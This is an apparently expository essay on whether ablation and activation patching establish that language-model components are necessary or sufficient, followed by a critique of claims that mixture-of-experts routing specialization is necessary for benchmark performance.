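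Real components often add to the evidence for an answer instead of acting as logic gates. Suppose A and B each add 2 to the logit of the right answer, and the rest of the model favors a wrong answer by 3. The model then needs both components to answer correctly, so the circuit looks like an AND gate. If the rest of the model favors the wrong answer by only 1, either component is enough, so the same circuit looks like an OR gate. Only the difficulty of the prompt has changed. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise against using accuracy to search for components, because one that contributes a lot may seem irrelevant if removing it doesn't change the model's answer.

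### Two tests on real circuits

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should add "Mary", the name that appears only once. The paper traced this behavior to 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" is repeated, others steer attention away from it, and three heads called Name Movers copy the remaining name to the output.

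In the intact model, the logit of "Mary" exceeds that of "John" by 3.56 on average. When the researchers kept the circuit and ablated all the other heads, this difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit retained 87 percent of it. This is good evidence that the circuit is nearly sufficient, but only when the rest of the model still contributes. The researchers left every feed-forward network running, and ablating all those after the first layer made the model unable to do the task. They also replaced each ablated head's output with its average over sentences with the same structure, which preserved information about grammar.

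Surprisingly, ablating all three Name Movers reduced the logit difference by only 5 percent, because other heads copied the name instead. Wang, Variengien and colleagues named the eight with the largest effects Backup Name Movers. The heads that normally write the answer were therefore not necessary for it, as in an OR circuit.

To look for other missing components, they removed the same heads from the circuit and the whole model, then compared the two. If the circuit contains everything that matters, their logit differences should stay close whichever heads are removed. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so they tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets chosen by a search for the largest gap. The first two kinds gave small gaps. The search found subsets that left the circuit's and the model's logit differences 3.09 apart, 87 percent of the original logit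 difference, so the circuit was incomplete.

*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (Kim, Valentino and Freitas, 2024) applied both tests to a circuit in GPT-2 Medium. The model has to complete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" with "C" rather than "B". When the arguments used letters, ablating the circuit's heads reduced performance, and keeping only those heads restored it completely. When the arguments used words and had false premises, such as "All people are blond", the circuit was still necessary but no longer sufficient. A circuit can therefore be sufficient for some prompts but not for others with the same logic.

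Kim, Valentino and Freitas then tested the circuit on 15 valid forms of argument. It was necessary for ten, and also sufficient for five of those. "Sufficient" here means that the circuit reproduces the model's performance, even if that performance is poor. For one of the five, the model preferred the right term only 43 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing between the two terms. They emphasize that the circuit was necessary and sufficient for every form on which the model reached 60 percent accuracy. That claim would not hold with a slightly lower cutoff, because the model reached 59 percent on the next form and the circuit was not sufficient for it.

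### How often is a component necessary?

Judea Pearl defined probabilities of causation for cases in which an effect depends on a cause only some of the time. To apply them to ablation, let $Y_1$ be 1 if the intact model answers a randomly chosen prompt correctly, and let $Y_0$ be 1 if it does so with the component ablated. Then

$$PN = P(Y_0=0 \mid Y_1=1)$$
$$PS = P(Y_1=1 \mid Y_0=0)$$
$$PNS = P(Y_1=1,\;Y_0=0)$$

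The probability of necessity (PN) is the share of the intact model's correct answers that ablating the component would make wrong. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share of the ablated model's errors that restoring the component would correct. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all prompts that the model answers correctly with the component and incorrectly without it.

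Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, showed how far average results can determine these values. If the model's accuracy is $p_1$ when intact and $p_0$ when ablated, then

$$\max(0,\;p_1-p_0)\;\leq\;PNS\;\leq\;\min(p_1,\;1-p_0)$$

Suppose a model's accuracy is 90 percent when it is intact and 30 percent after ablation. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) must then lie between 0.6 and 0.7. The table shows the two extremes for 1,000 prompts.

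| | Ablation never corrects an error | Ablation corrects every error |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both runs | 300 | 200 |
| Right only when intact | 600 | 700 |
| Right only when ablated | 0 | 100 |
| Wrong in both runs | 100 | 0 |
| PNS | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| PN | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| PS | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The range exists because ablation might correct some answers, as when Li and colleagues' ablations raised the accuracy of some bracket models. If a researcher can rule out such corrections, PNS equals the fall in accuracy.

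Medical researchers can't avoid such a range, because no patient can both take a drug and not take it. With a language model, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the intervention and count how many prompts fall into each row of the table. Reporting only average accuracies discards these counts.

Joshi and colleagues argue that ablation and patching, as researchers normally report them, can't establish that a component is necessary. The reported result is an average effect over many prompts, which on Pearl's ladder of causation is evidence about an intervention. Necessity is a counterfactual claim that the output for a particular prompt would have been different without the component. They say that establishing such a claim requires a structural model, a set of equations that specifies what stays fixed when the component changes.

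Their argument is correct for averages, since the averages in the example are consistent with any PNS between 0.6 and 0.7. It is less convincing when a researcher reruns the same prompt, because the network's code and weights supply the equations and the prompt fixes the input. If the model's tokens are sampled at random, the researcher can reuse the same random draws. The second run then shows what this network would have produced on this prompt with the component's activations set to the chosen value.

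But the result of the rerun applies only to the kind of ablation the researcher chose. In a mixture-of-experts model, "without expert 5" could mean that the router still chooses the expert but its output is set to zero, or that the router can't choose it and sends the token to the next-best expert instead. The model might fail in one case and succeed in the other, and neither case is the only correct meaning of "without". Joshi and colleagues list as an open question when patching a transformer amounts to a counterfactual.

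A rerun also doesn't show what would happen on other prompts, or whether another component could have produced the same answer. Joshi and colleagues treat uniqueness, the claim that no other component could have produced it, as separate from necessity. Establishing uniqueness requires ruling out the other components.

### Backup components

When a component is ablated, backup components make up for part of its lost contribution, which researchers call self-repair or the Hydra effect. The ablated component then looks less important than it normally is. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the 2023 paper that named the Hydra effect found that backups made up for about 70 percent of the lost contribution. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 2 to the right answer's logit would reduce the logit by only 0.6. A researcher who ranks heads by the effect of ablating them would place it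 below a head that adds 1 and has no backup.

A small effect therefore doesn't show that the model wasn't using the component. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) makes the same point about features and concludes that necessity and sufficiency are relative to the interventions and contexts researchers have tested.

Ablating several components together can expose backups. Another solution is path patching, which changes what one component sends to a chosen recipient while holding the other heads' outputs fixed. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used it to find the Name Movers, measuring each head's direct effect on the output. They suggest that GPT-2 developed backups because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

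### Damage and the choice of replacement

Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Suppose a component outputs 11 when the answer is yes and 9 when it is no, and the next layer subtracts 10 to get a signal of +1 or −1. The table shows the signal for a prompt whose answer is yes.

| Replacement value | Component's output | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact) | 11 | +1 |
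| Average over many prompts | 10 | 0 |
| Value from a "no" prompt | 9 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −10 |

Replacing a component's output with its average removes the component's information about the answer. Replacing it with the value from a "no" prompt adds support for the wrong answer, so the measured effect is twice as large. Zero is far outside the range that the next layer normally receives, so using it could disrupt unrelated computations. Wang, Variengien and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results and used averages instead. An average can also be unnatural, because the component may never produce that value.

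The field has no standard way to ablate or patch a component. *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) notes that some researchers add random noise to a component while others set it to zero. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2024) found little consensus on the details of patching. These details can decide the result. Heimersheim and Nanda report that slightly reducing the noise used in a well-known study of factual recall can let the model give the right answer despite the corruption.

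An ablation that causes general damage can produce a high probability of necessity. For example, suppressing the late-layer "standing committee" of experts that Wang, Xu and colleagues describe cut accuracy from 39 to 3 percent. By Tian and Pearl's bounds, this means the suppression destroyed at least 92 percent of the correct answers. But the model often stopped answering, so the experts may have been necessary for producing any sensible text, rather than for answering exam questions in particular.

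A researcher can separate these possibilities by checking the effect on unrelated tasks. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend using replacement values that occur naturally in the model. To test whether the procedure itself causes damage, they recommend making edits that should have no effect.

A patch that damages the model's computation can also look like evidence of sufficiency. In a denoising experiment, the model starts out strongly favoring the wrong answer. A patch that merely disrupts the model will reduce that answer's lead by making the predictions more even. The logit difference then seems to show partial recovery, although the patch hasn't restored any knowledge of the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking each answer's probability separately.

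### Routes that the model doesn't normally use

Patching can change a model's output through a route that was inactive before the intervention. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example of this from Makelov and colleagues (2024).

Suppose a layer has two activations, $u$ and $v$. The first is 1 for landmarks in Rome and −1 for landmarks in Paris, but no later part of the model uses it. The second would strongly affect the answer, but it is 0 on every normal prompt. The model actually gets the city from some other layer. A researcher patches the direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ from a Rome prompt into a Paris prompt. The two prompts' activations differ by $(2,0)$, and the part of this difference that lies along the patched direction is $(1,1)$. The patched activations are therefore

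$$(-1,0)+(1,1)=(0,1)$$

Now $v$ is 1, and the model changes its answer to "Rome". The researcher has found a reliable way to control the answer, but the model doesn't normally use either activation to choose it. Ablating this layer wouldn't change the model's ordinary answers, so running both tests would reveal the mistake in this example. In a real model, backups could also explain why an ablation had no effect, so the researcher would still need to trace which later components respond to the patch.

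### Several circuits that fit

Different circuits may pass the test for sufficiency equally well. Wang, Variengien and colleagues compared their circuit with a simpler one that left out the Negative Name Movers, which are heads that reduce the correct name's logit, and the Backup Name Movers. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. But when they removed further heads, the whole model did much better than the simpler circuit because the model still had the Backup Name Movers.

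The simpler circuit does well at least partly because the effects of its omissions cancel out. Leaving out components that help the answer lowers the logit difference, while leaving out those that oppose it raises the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem, since a circuit can match the model's performance with only half of the helpful components if it also omits all the opposing ones. Comparing the full distributions of predicted tokens instead of only two names partly addresses this, but it also counts differences unrelated to the task.

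Even without cancellation, which components belong to a circuit depends on how much of the model's performance the circuit has to preserve. One circuit might retain 80 percent of performance with 1 percent of the model's components, while another retains 90 percent with 10 percent of them. Both results can be correct, so neither circuit is *the* mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran repeated searches and found different circuits that worked equally well, which suggests that this problem is common.

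### Assumptions that papers don't state

Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that many papers make causal claims without stating their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a measurement to support such a claim. For activation patching, they list three: the chosen components account for every causal pathway, patching does not activate dormant circuits, and the performance measure reflects the property of interest.

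An audit of ten interpretability papers found that none had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed these assumptions in part, and four did not discuss them at all. Five papers used a measure such as faithfulness (how well a circuit reproduces the model's performance) to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions, and three more did so partially.

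The audit shows that several prominent papers lack explicit statements, but it is weak evidence about the whole field because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person coded them. In a further audit of 30 papers, two coders again found no such sections, but they saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal one. They agreed in only 57 percent of cases on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions.

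The audit also seems too harsh on *Interpretability in the Wild*. Lin and Liu code the paper as having no test that could prove its claims wrong, but it tested whether its circuit was complete by searching for missing components, and the circuit failed that test. The paper just didn't call completeness an identification assumption.

Joshi and colleagues examined the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. They rated the strength of each claim largely by its verbs, such as "encodes" or "mediates". Since researchers may use these words loosely by convention, the result doesn't show that half of the claims are wrong.

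### What patching one component at a time can miss

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) examines an assumption researchers make when they combine separate measurements into one circuit. If patching a head changes the answer's logit by 0.5, a researcher may assume the head would still contribute 0.5 after an earlier head had changed. Patching one head at a time usually can't test this assumption.

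For example, suppose head A feeds head B, and B normally outputs the same number as A. Call their outputs $a$ and $b$, and let both be 0 on the clean prompt. Two possible mechanisms for the final output are $y=b$ and $y=b+a(b-a)$.

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $y=b$ | $y=b+a(b-a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patch A, let B recompute | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
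| Patch A, hold B at 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The two mechanisms give the same output whenever the researcher patches only A or only B, whatever value the patch uses, but they differ when the researcher patches A and also holds B fixed. When $a$ is 1, raising $b$ from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the output under the first mechanism and 2 under the second.

Kadu and colleagues calculated how much can stay hidden in this way. A cubic polynomial in two variables has 10 coefficients. If each head's output is a linear function of the earlier one's, single patches can determine only 7 independent combinations of those coefficients, leaving 30 percent undetermined. With five heads, single patches can determine only 16 combinations of 56 coefficients, leaving 71 percent undetermined.

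Those percentages apply to idealized connections. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, single patches could in principle distinguish every such formula, but some differences were very small. Kadu and colleagues predicted an interaction from the connection, and in 171 runs its mean-square effect was more than ten times as large when they patched both places at once as when they patched only one.

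Kadu and colleagues also tested the assumption directly in the GPT-2 circuit for choosing the right name. Changing a head that steers attention away from the repeated name altered a Name Mover's effect by only 2.62 percent of its typical size in the median run. They repeated the test on 24 new prompts, with criteria set in advance, and again found small changes. This supports reusing the Name Mover's measured effect, at least for this pair of heads and with the Name Mover's output held fixed. They call the result exploratory, partly because their comparison with control heads was inconclusive.

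Interactions between components affect whether each one is necessary. An extreme example is an OR circuit, where either A or B is enough to produce the output. A contributes nothing while B works, but the output depends on A once B fails, so no measurement of A with B intact can show how much the model would depend on A without B.

### Causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient

The philosopher John Mackie described a more suitable category in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). If a short circuit starts a house fire, it isn't sufficient by itself, because the fire also needs oxygen and something flammable nearby. It isn't necessary either, because a dropped cigarette could have started a fire. But the short circuit is an essential part of a set of conditions that together are sufficient. Mackie called this an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient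 condition.

The Name Movers roughly fit this description. They can produce the right name with the feed-forward networks and the heads that identify the repeated name, but not without them. The model can also produce the name with backups in place of the Name Movers, so the combination that includes the Name Movers isn't necessary. A researcher who requires every cause to be necessary or sufficient by itself would wrongly conclude that the Name Movers don't cause the answer.

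Neuroscientists have had a similar dispute. They often call neurons "necessary and sufficient" for a behavior if silencing the neurons stops it and artificially activating them triggers it. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and Sufficient" in Biology Is Not Necessarily Necessary*, argue that this misuses a term from logic, where a condition is necessary and sufficient for a behavior if the two always occur together. Silencing tests the neurons' natural activity, whereas stimulation tests artificial activity, so the two results don't show that a single condition is both necessary and sufficient. They suggest "indispensable and inducing" instead, but would prefer researchers to spell out what each experiment shows.

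Gomez-Marin (2017), in *Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior*, argues that such experiments establish only that a behavior depends on a circuit under certain manipulations. Explaining the behavior would also require a theory of what the animal is doing. By this standard, *Interpretability in the Wild* does better than a list of important heads, because it proposes both a role for each group of heads and an algorithm for choosing the name.

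Experiments on language models avoid some of the biologists' difficulties, because researchers can insert activations that the model itself produced on another prompt and can repeat a run exactly. But the tests still don't match, because noising starts from a working run and denoising from a broken one. "Sufficient" is also ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues use it when changing a component is enough to change the output, whereas Heimersheim and Nanda use it when a component's clean activity is enough to restore the right answer. A single component of an AND circuit is sufficient only in the first sense, because breaking it changes the output but restoring it alone doesn't bring back the right answer.

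Researchers can avoid these problems by stating the prompts, the replacement values, the size of the effect and which parts of the model they left running.

| Result | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| Replacing a component with its average cuts accuracy from 90 to 30 percent | On these prompts, most of the model's accuracy depends on how the component's activity varies |
| Ablating a component changes little | The rest of the model can do without it under this ablation |
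| Ablating A or B changes little, but ablating both destroys the behavior | Either component can support the behavior if the rest of the model is working |
| Restoring a component in a corrupted run brings back the right answer | With the rest of the model running, its clean activity is enough to restore this answer |
| A circuit keeps 87 percent of the logit difference when other heads are ablated | Together with the parts left running, the circuit reproduces most of the behavior on these prompts |

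## Is specialization necessary or sufficient for good performance?

Wang and colleagues write that a positive correlation between specialization and some benchmark scores "demonstrates that specialization is a necessary but not sufficient condition" for performance. The correlation is doubtful, since their tables give only 0.19 for AIME and 0.07 for LiveCodeBench. But even a strong correlation wouldn't support the necessity claim, because it describes how scores vary with specialization across a whole sample, and specialization is necessary only if no model performs well without it.

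### Two samples of eight models

Suppose someone claims that a mixture-of-experts model needs a routing specialization of at least 0.5 to score 80 percent. The table shows two invented samples.

| Routing specialization | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores in sample A | 20 | 30 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 0.84 |
| Scores in sample B | 50 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 30 | 60 | 0.03 |

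In sample A, specialization correlates strongly with score, but the claim that a model needs a specialization of at least 0.5 to reach 80 is false, because one model scores 80 with a specialization of 0.3. In sample B, the claim holds even though there is almost no correlation, because both models that reach 80 have a specialization of at least 0.5. The most specialized models in sample B score only 30 and 60, so high specialization isn't sufficient for a score of 80, and specialization would be useless for forecasting scores in that sample.

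Specialization can therefore be necessary for good performance without predicting it. One can test whether it is necessary by looking for a high-scoring model that isn't specialized. Finding none in sample B is weak evidence that it is necessary, because two high scorers placed at random would both fall in the more specialized half 21 percent of the time.

### Necessary condition analysis

Social scientists can use Necessary Condition Analysis to test whether a condition is necessary for an outcome in continuous data (Dul, van der Laan and Kuik, 2018, *A Statistical Significance Test for Necessary Condition Analysis*). The researcher plots each case with the condition $X$ on the horizontal axis and the outcome $Y$ on the vertical axis, then draws a ceiling line over the data. If high outcomes require high values of the condition, the upper left corner of the plot is empty.

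The method's online guide expresses this formally in *Chapter 5 NCA’s mathematical backgrounds*. If $f$ is a rising ceiling, then

$$Y = y_c \;\Rightarrow\; X \geq f^{-1}(y_c)$$

so the ceiling shows how much of the condition each level of the outcome requires. A simple ceiling is a staircase whose height at any point is the best score of any model with that much specialization or less. In sample B the staircase reaches 80 at a specialization of 0.5. In sample A it reaches 80 at 0.3.

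The effect size is the empty area above the ceiling, divided by the area of the rectangle that just contains the data:

$$d = \frac{\text{empty area above the ceiling}}{\text{area of the rectangle}}$$

The effect size is 0.37 in sample A and 0.31 in sample B. Sample A has the larger value, even though it contains the counterexample, because its rising trend also leaves the upper left corner fairly empty. The effect size summarizes the whole range, so it can't confirm a claim about one threshold.

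Almost any sample will give a positive effect size. With the staircase ceiling, the effect size is zero only if the best model is also the least specialized. With eight models, that happens by chance in one sample out of eight. The permutation test therefore shuffles the scores among the models many times, recalculates the effect size each time, and finds the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one. A small share suggests that the empty corner isn't due to chance.

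*Chapter 4 Data analysis* defines an outlier as a case whose removal changes the effect size a lot. The model at 0.3 in sample A fits this definition, since removing it raises the effect size from 0.37 to 0.59. But it is also the counterexample to the claim, so a researcher would need independent evidence of an error before dropping it.

The guide's *Chapter 2 Theory* allows claims that a condition is "typically" necessary, with some exceptions. *NCA FAQs* distinguishes necessity "in kind" ("$X$ is necessary for $Y$") from necessity "in degree", which specifies a level of $X$ that is necessary for a level of $Y$. The claim in DBES is only about necessity in kind.

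*Chapter 6 NCA's statistics* says that the method "does not predict Y" (here, the score), because the ceiling limits how high a score can be but does not determine where below that limit it will fall.

### Testing the claim on the DBES data

A high score on AIME does not require a routing specialization above 0.35. GLM-4.6 scores 93.9 percent with a specialization of 0.35, while Qwen3-235B, with 0.74, scores 81.5 percent in the paper's table and 92.3 percent in its later release. GLM-4.6 also has the best score on LiveCodeBench, with a specialization of 0.30 compared with Qwen3-235B's 0.64. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-R1 scores within half a point of Qwen3-235B with a specialization of 0.10 compared with 0.49.

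The staircase ceiling for AIME gives an effect size of 0.22. Three models' scores can be arranged in only six ways, and three of them give an effect size at least that large, so the permutation test gives $p = 0.5$. The lowest possible $p$ with three models is 1/6, so even a perfect pattern could not have been significant.

Almost any conclusion is possible, depending on the threshold. In the next table, a model succeeds if its published AIME score is at least 80. The table gives inclusion (how many successful models have the property) and coverage (how many models with the property succeed).

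| Specialization required | Inclusion | Coverage | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 3 | Necessary but not sufficient |
| 0.3 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | Necessary and sufficient |
| 0.5 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 | Sufficient but not necessary |

A researcher who could pick the threshold after seeing the scores could therefore support whichever claim they preferred. The pattern also depends on which score is used for DeepSeek-R1. With the 87.5 that NVIDIA lists for the version in the study, all three models succeed, and specialization no longer looks necessary at any threshold above 0.24.

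Models without experts can also do well. In the same table of scores, Qwen3-32B, an ordinary dense model, scores 72.9 percent on AIME, two points more than Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model with a similar total size. Qwen3-32B also scores higher on LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam. It uses all its parameters on every token, while Qwen3-30B uses about a tenth of them, but its scores still show that expert specialization isn't necessary for good performance.

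There is better evidence that specialization is not sufficient for good performance. Qwen3-30B-Thinking has a specialization of 0.67 on AIME, nearly twice GLM-4.6's, but the AIME score given for Qwen3-30B is 23 points lower than GLM-4.6's. Wang and colleagues left Qwen3-30B out of their correlations because it has few active parameters, but a specialized model can perform poorly for exactly that reason.

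A weaker version of the necessity claim might still be true, namely that a mixture-of-experts model needs a routing specialization of at least 0.2 to score high on AIME. The models in DBES can't test this because their lowest specialization on AIME is 0.24. Testing it would require models with nearly even routing within each domain.

A mixture-of-experts model can benefit from its extra parameters only if its experts compute different functions. If every expert in a layer computed the same function, choosing among them would make no difference, and the layer would be no more capable than one with a single expert. Some specialization is therefore necessary, but it needn't be by subject. Experts that close brackets or complete chemical suffixes could be very useful even if the router used all experts about equally on both legal and medical text.

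### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested whether image classifiers need selective units by changing the property during training. Their units were feature maps, each of which detects one learned pattern across an image. For each unit they calculated

$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

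where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class of images that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1. At 0.35, a unit responds about twice as strongly to its favorite class as to the others.

Most earlier studies had removed single units from finished networks and reached conflicting conclusions. Leavitt and Morcos point out that removal damages a network whose training assumed the unit would be there, so it can't show whether the network had to learn selective units in the first place. Backup units can also mask the effect of a removal. They instead added a term to the training loss:

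$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\overline{SI}$$

Here $\overline{SI}$ is the average selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ penalizes selectivity and a positive one rewards it. They trained 20 networks at each setting. They didn't regularize selectivity in the output layer, since a classifier's outputs have to be class-selective.

| Network and images | Change in average selectivity | Effect on test accuracy |
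|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | From 0.35 to 0.22 | Rose from 51.6 to 53.6 percent |
| | From 0.35 to 0.12 | No significant difference |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | Divided by 2.5 | No effect |
| | Divided by 20 | Fell by about 2 percent |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR10 | Divided by 5 | Fell by 0.5 percent |
| | Divided by 10 | Fell by about 1 percent |

A network could in principle avoid the penalty by spreading its selectivity across units, so that a weighted sum of units favored one class but no single unit did. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared the networks' internal representations using a method that ignores such rearrangements, and found that penalized networks differed more from ordinary ones than from each other. They also searched for the most selective weighted sums, which became less selective as the penalty grew. But these sums changed little in the last two convolutional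 layers, so class information seems to have remained close to the output.

Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the smallest setting. In ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25 percent at $\alpha = 5$. Most units still responded to at least 80 percent of images after accuracy had clearly dropped, so units that stopped responding to most images do not seem to explain the drop.

The paper concludes that class selectivity is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for good performance. Some networks were accurate despite low selectivity, which shows that the levels networks normally learn are not necessary, regardless of how training reduced them. A much lower level might still be necessary, because ResNet18's accuracy dropped more and more as average selectivity fell below about 0.10. Other networks were highly selective but inaccurate, so selectivity is not sufficient. It is less certain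 that selectivity itself caused the harm, since a strong extra term in the loss can disrupt training in other ways.

Leavitt and Morcos note that their results cover only convolutional networks that classify images. A unit's selectivity also differs from an expert's specialization. Only their method carries over to language models, where researchers can train models that differ in expert specialization and compare their performance.

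### Routers that learn nothing

Earlier experiments on mixture-of-experts models did something similar by preventing the router from learning. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) compared learned routers with frozen ones, which kept their random initial weights, and with routers that received new random weights at every training step. Models with frozen routers performed almost as well as those with learned routers, but models whose routers received new weights at every step did worse.

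A frozen router sends similar tokens to the same experts, so those experts can specialize in the tokens they receive. They can't do this if the router changes at every step. The results suggest that keeping the division of tokens stable matters more than learning it.

*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports 62 experiments on models with 76 to 84 million parameters. Five versions of a router that compares tokens with learned reference points reached perplexities between 33.93 and 34.72, where lower is better. The paper treats differences under 1 point as equivalent and concludes that the layout of the routing doesn't determine quality. It extends this conclusion to fixed random routing and to hash routing, which assigns tokens to experts by a fixed rule, but those methods and a version that used only one expert per token were 1.1 to 2.2 points worse. A standard learned router reached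 32.76, better than all five versions, though it had 5.3 times as many routing parameters. The results better support the conclusion that learned routing gave these small models a modest advantage.

In *Self-Routing* (2026), the router has no parameters of its own and takes its scores directly from the token's hidden vector. In small GPT-2-style models, it performed about as well as a learned router on most tests, while random routing performed substantially worse. After the earliest layers, it also used the experts more evenly than the learned router did. This is evidence that good performance doesn't require concentrated routing, which the routing specialization index measures, but it doesn't show that the experts themselves were similar.

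### Changing the balance between experts

Developers influence specialization through the penalty that encourages even use of experts. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) explains that a stronger penalty can harm performance on the main task when it conflicts with specialization. One alternative removes the penalty and gives each expert a bias that affects only whether the router selects it. After each batch, training lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones.

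The amount of text over which the penalty measures balance also matters. Training systems split each batch into smaller micro-batches. If the penalty requires even use of the experts within each micro-batch, and one micro-batch is mostly code, the router has to spread code across all the experts. Measuring balance over the whole batch lets the router send code to some experts and literature to others, as long as total use is even.

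*Demons in the Detail* (2025) compared balancing expert load over the whole batch with balancing it within each micro-batch, in models with 3.4 to 43 billion parameters. Whole-batch balancing improved performance and made the experts more specialized by domain. On mathematical text, for example, the router selected many individual experts for more than 20 percent of tokens. With micro-batch balancing, the experts hardly specialized by domain.

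This is the best evidence that specialization helps performance, because a single change during training increased both in fairly large models. But the change also removed a restriction on the router, which may have improved performance in ways that don't depend on subject. The models with little domain specialization still worked, though less well, so the experiment supports the idea that specialization contributes to performance but doesn't show that it is necessary.

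### Forcing experts to specialize

Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, used an additional loss to train the router to choose an assigned expert for each task. They trained one-layer models on sentences about up to 50 kinds of fact, such as which country a city is in, and counted each kind as one task. The additional loss was the average of $-\ln q$ over all tokens, where $q$ is the router's probability for the expert assigned to the token's task. It is zero only when $q = 1$ for every token.

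Training with this loss produced a clear match between tasks and experts, while the ordinary loss and a balancing penalty each produced diffuse routing. The three methods reached comparable accuracy, although task-based routing was usually slightly more accurate when there were more experts. Clear specialization was therefore not necessary for good accuracy in these models, and imposing it added little.

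Nandakumar and colleagues also proved that a one-layer model with a separate expert for each task can solve such tasks almost perfectly. They proved this by choosing the weights, so the result shows that complete specialization is compatible with high accuracy. It doesn't show that training would find this solution, or that a model with shared experts couldn't do as well.

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic MoE*, rewarded a different kind of concentration. Their loss pushes the router to give some experts clearly higher probabilities than others for each token. They also trained experts to work in more varied combinations by choosing them at random from the router's top candidates. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 small add-on experts per layer, they removed each part of the method in turn and averaged the scores on nine benchmarks.

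| Training method | 1 expert in use | 2 experts | 4 experts | 6 experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 45.68 | 48.22 | 49.00 | 49.50 |
| Without the reward for clear preferences | 45.19 | 47.79 | 48.81 | 49.08 |
| Without the random combinations | 45.83 | 48.03 | 48.68 | 48.15 |

The reward for clear preferences added between 0.2 and 0.5 points, less than the standard deviation between runs of the full method. Random combinations added 1.35 points with six experts in use. The reward also applies to each token separately, so it doesn't necessarily increase specialization by domain. A router can have clear preferences for every token and still use all the experts equally over a whole legal text.

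Specialization can also rise when training conditions get worse. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) measured it by switching off one expert at a time and recording how much the loss rose on new text. In models with 128 experts, this increase was 2.3 times as large when training repeated the same data 32 times as when it repeated none. In models with 16 experts, it was 1.1 times as large. The experts had become harder to replace, but the study's main finding is that mixture-of-experts models overfit more to repeated data than other models do. Greater specialization by this measure therefore does not show that training went well.

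Useful experts aren't enough for good performance if the router doesn't select them. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* found that on tokens where the model was uncertain, other combinations of the same number of experts would often have predicted the text better. Retraining only the last layer's router, with every expert frozen, changed results on AIME for two models.

### The medical and legal intervention

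Wang and colleagues call their own training experiment the most critical validation of their metrics. They used the stiffness score and the group version of n-gram expertise to select experts in Qwen3-30B for medicine and law. They then trained the model on medical and legal text with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{base}} - \mu\sum_t \log p_t(G)$$

where $p_t(G)$ is the router's probability for the selected group $G$ at token $t$. The second term rewards the router for sending the text to those experts.

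Accuracy on medical and legal tasks rose from 66 to 94.48 percent, an absolute gain of 28.5 percentage points and a relative gain of about 43 percent. The paper reports a 42.8 percent absolute gain, but that figure is probably the relative gain.

The larger problem is that the paper reports no control. It compares the model before and after training on about 4.5 billion tokens of domain text, and that training could raise accuracy regardless of what the router did. A convincing experiment would have trained at least three versions of the model on the same text.

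| Version | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | How much the text improves accuracy on its own |
| Routing reward for a random group of experts | Whether concentrating the routing helps, whichever experts are chosen |
| Routing reward for the experts that DBES selects | Whether the metrics identify better experts than chance |

The version with random experts is especially important because the stiffness score averages zero for any fixed router, so selecting experts by that score may be close to selecting them at random.

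Average scores on general benchmarks also rose, by 10 percent. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that specialization need not reduce general ability. The increase could equally mean that the training taught something unrelated to medicine or law, such as how to answer in the expected format. If this experiment limited answers to 1,024 tokens, as the rest of the study did, the model might have scored higher simply by learning to write shorter answers.

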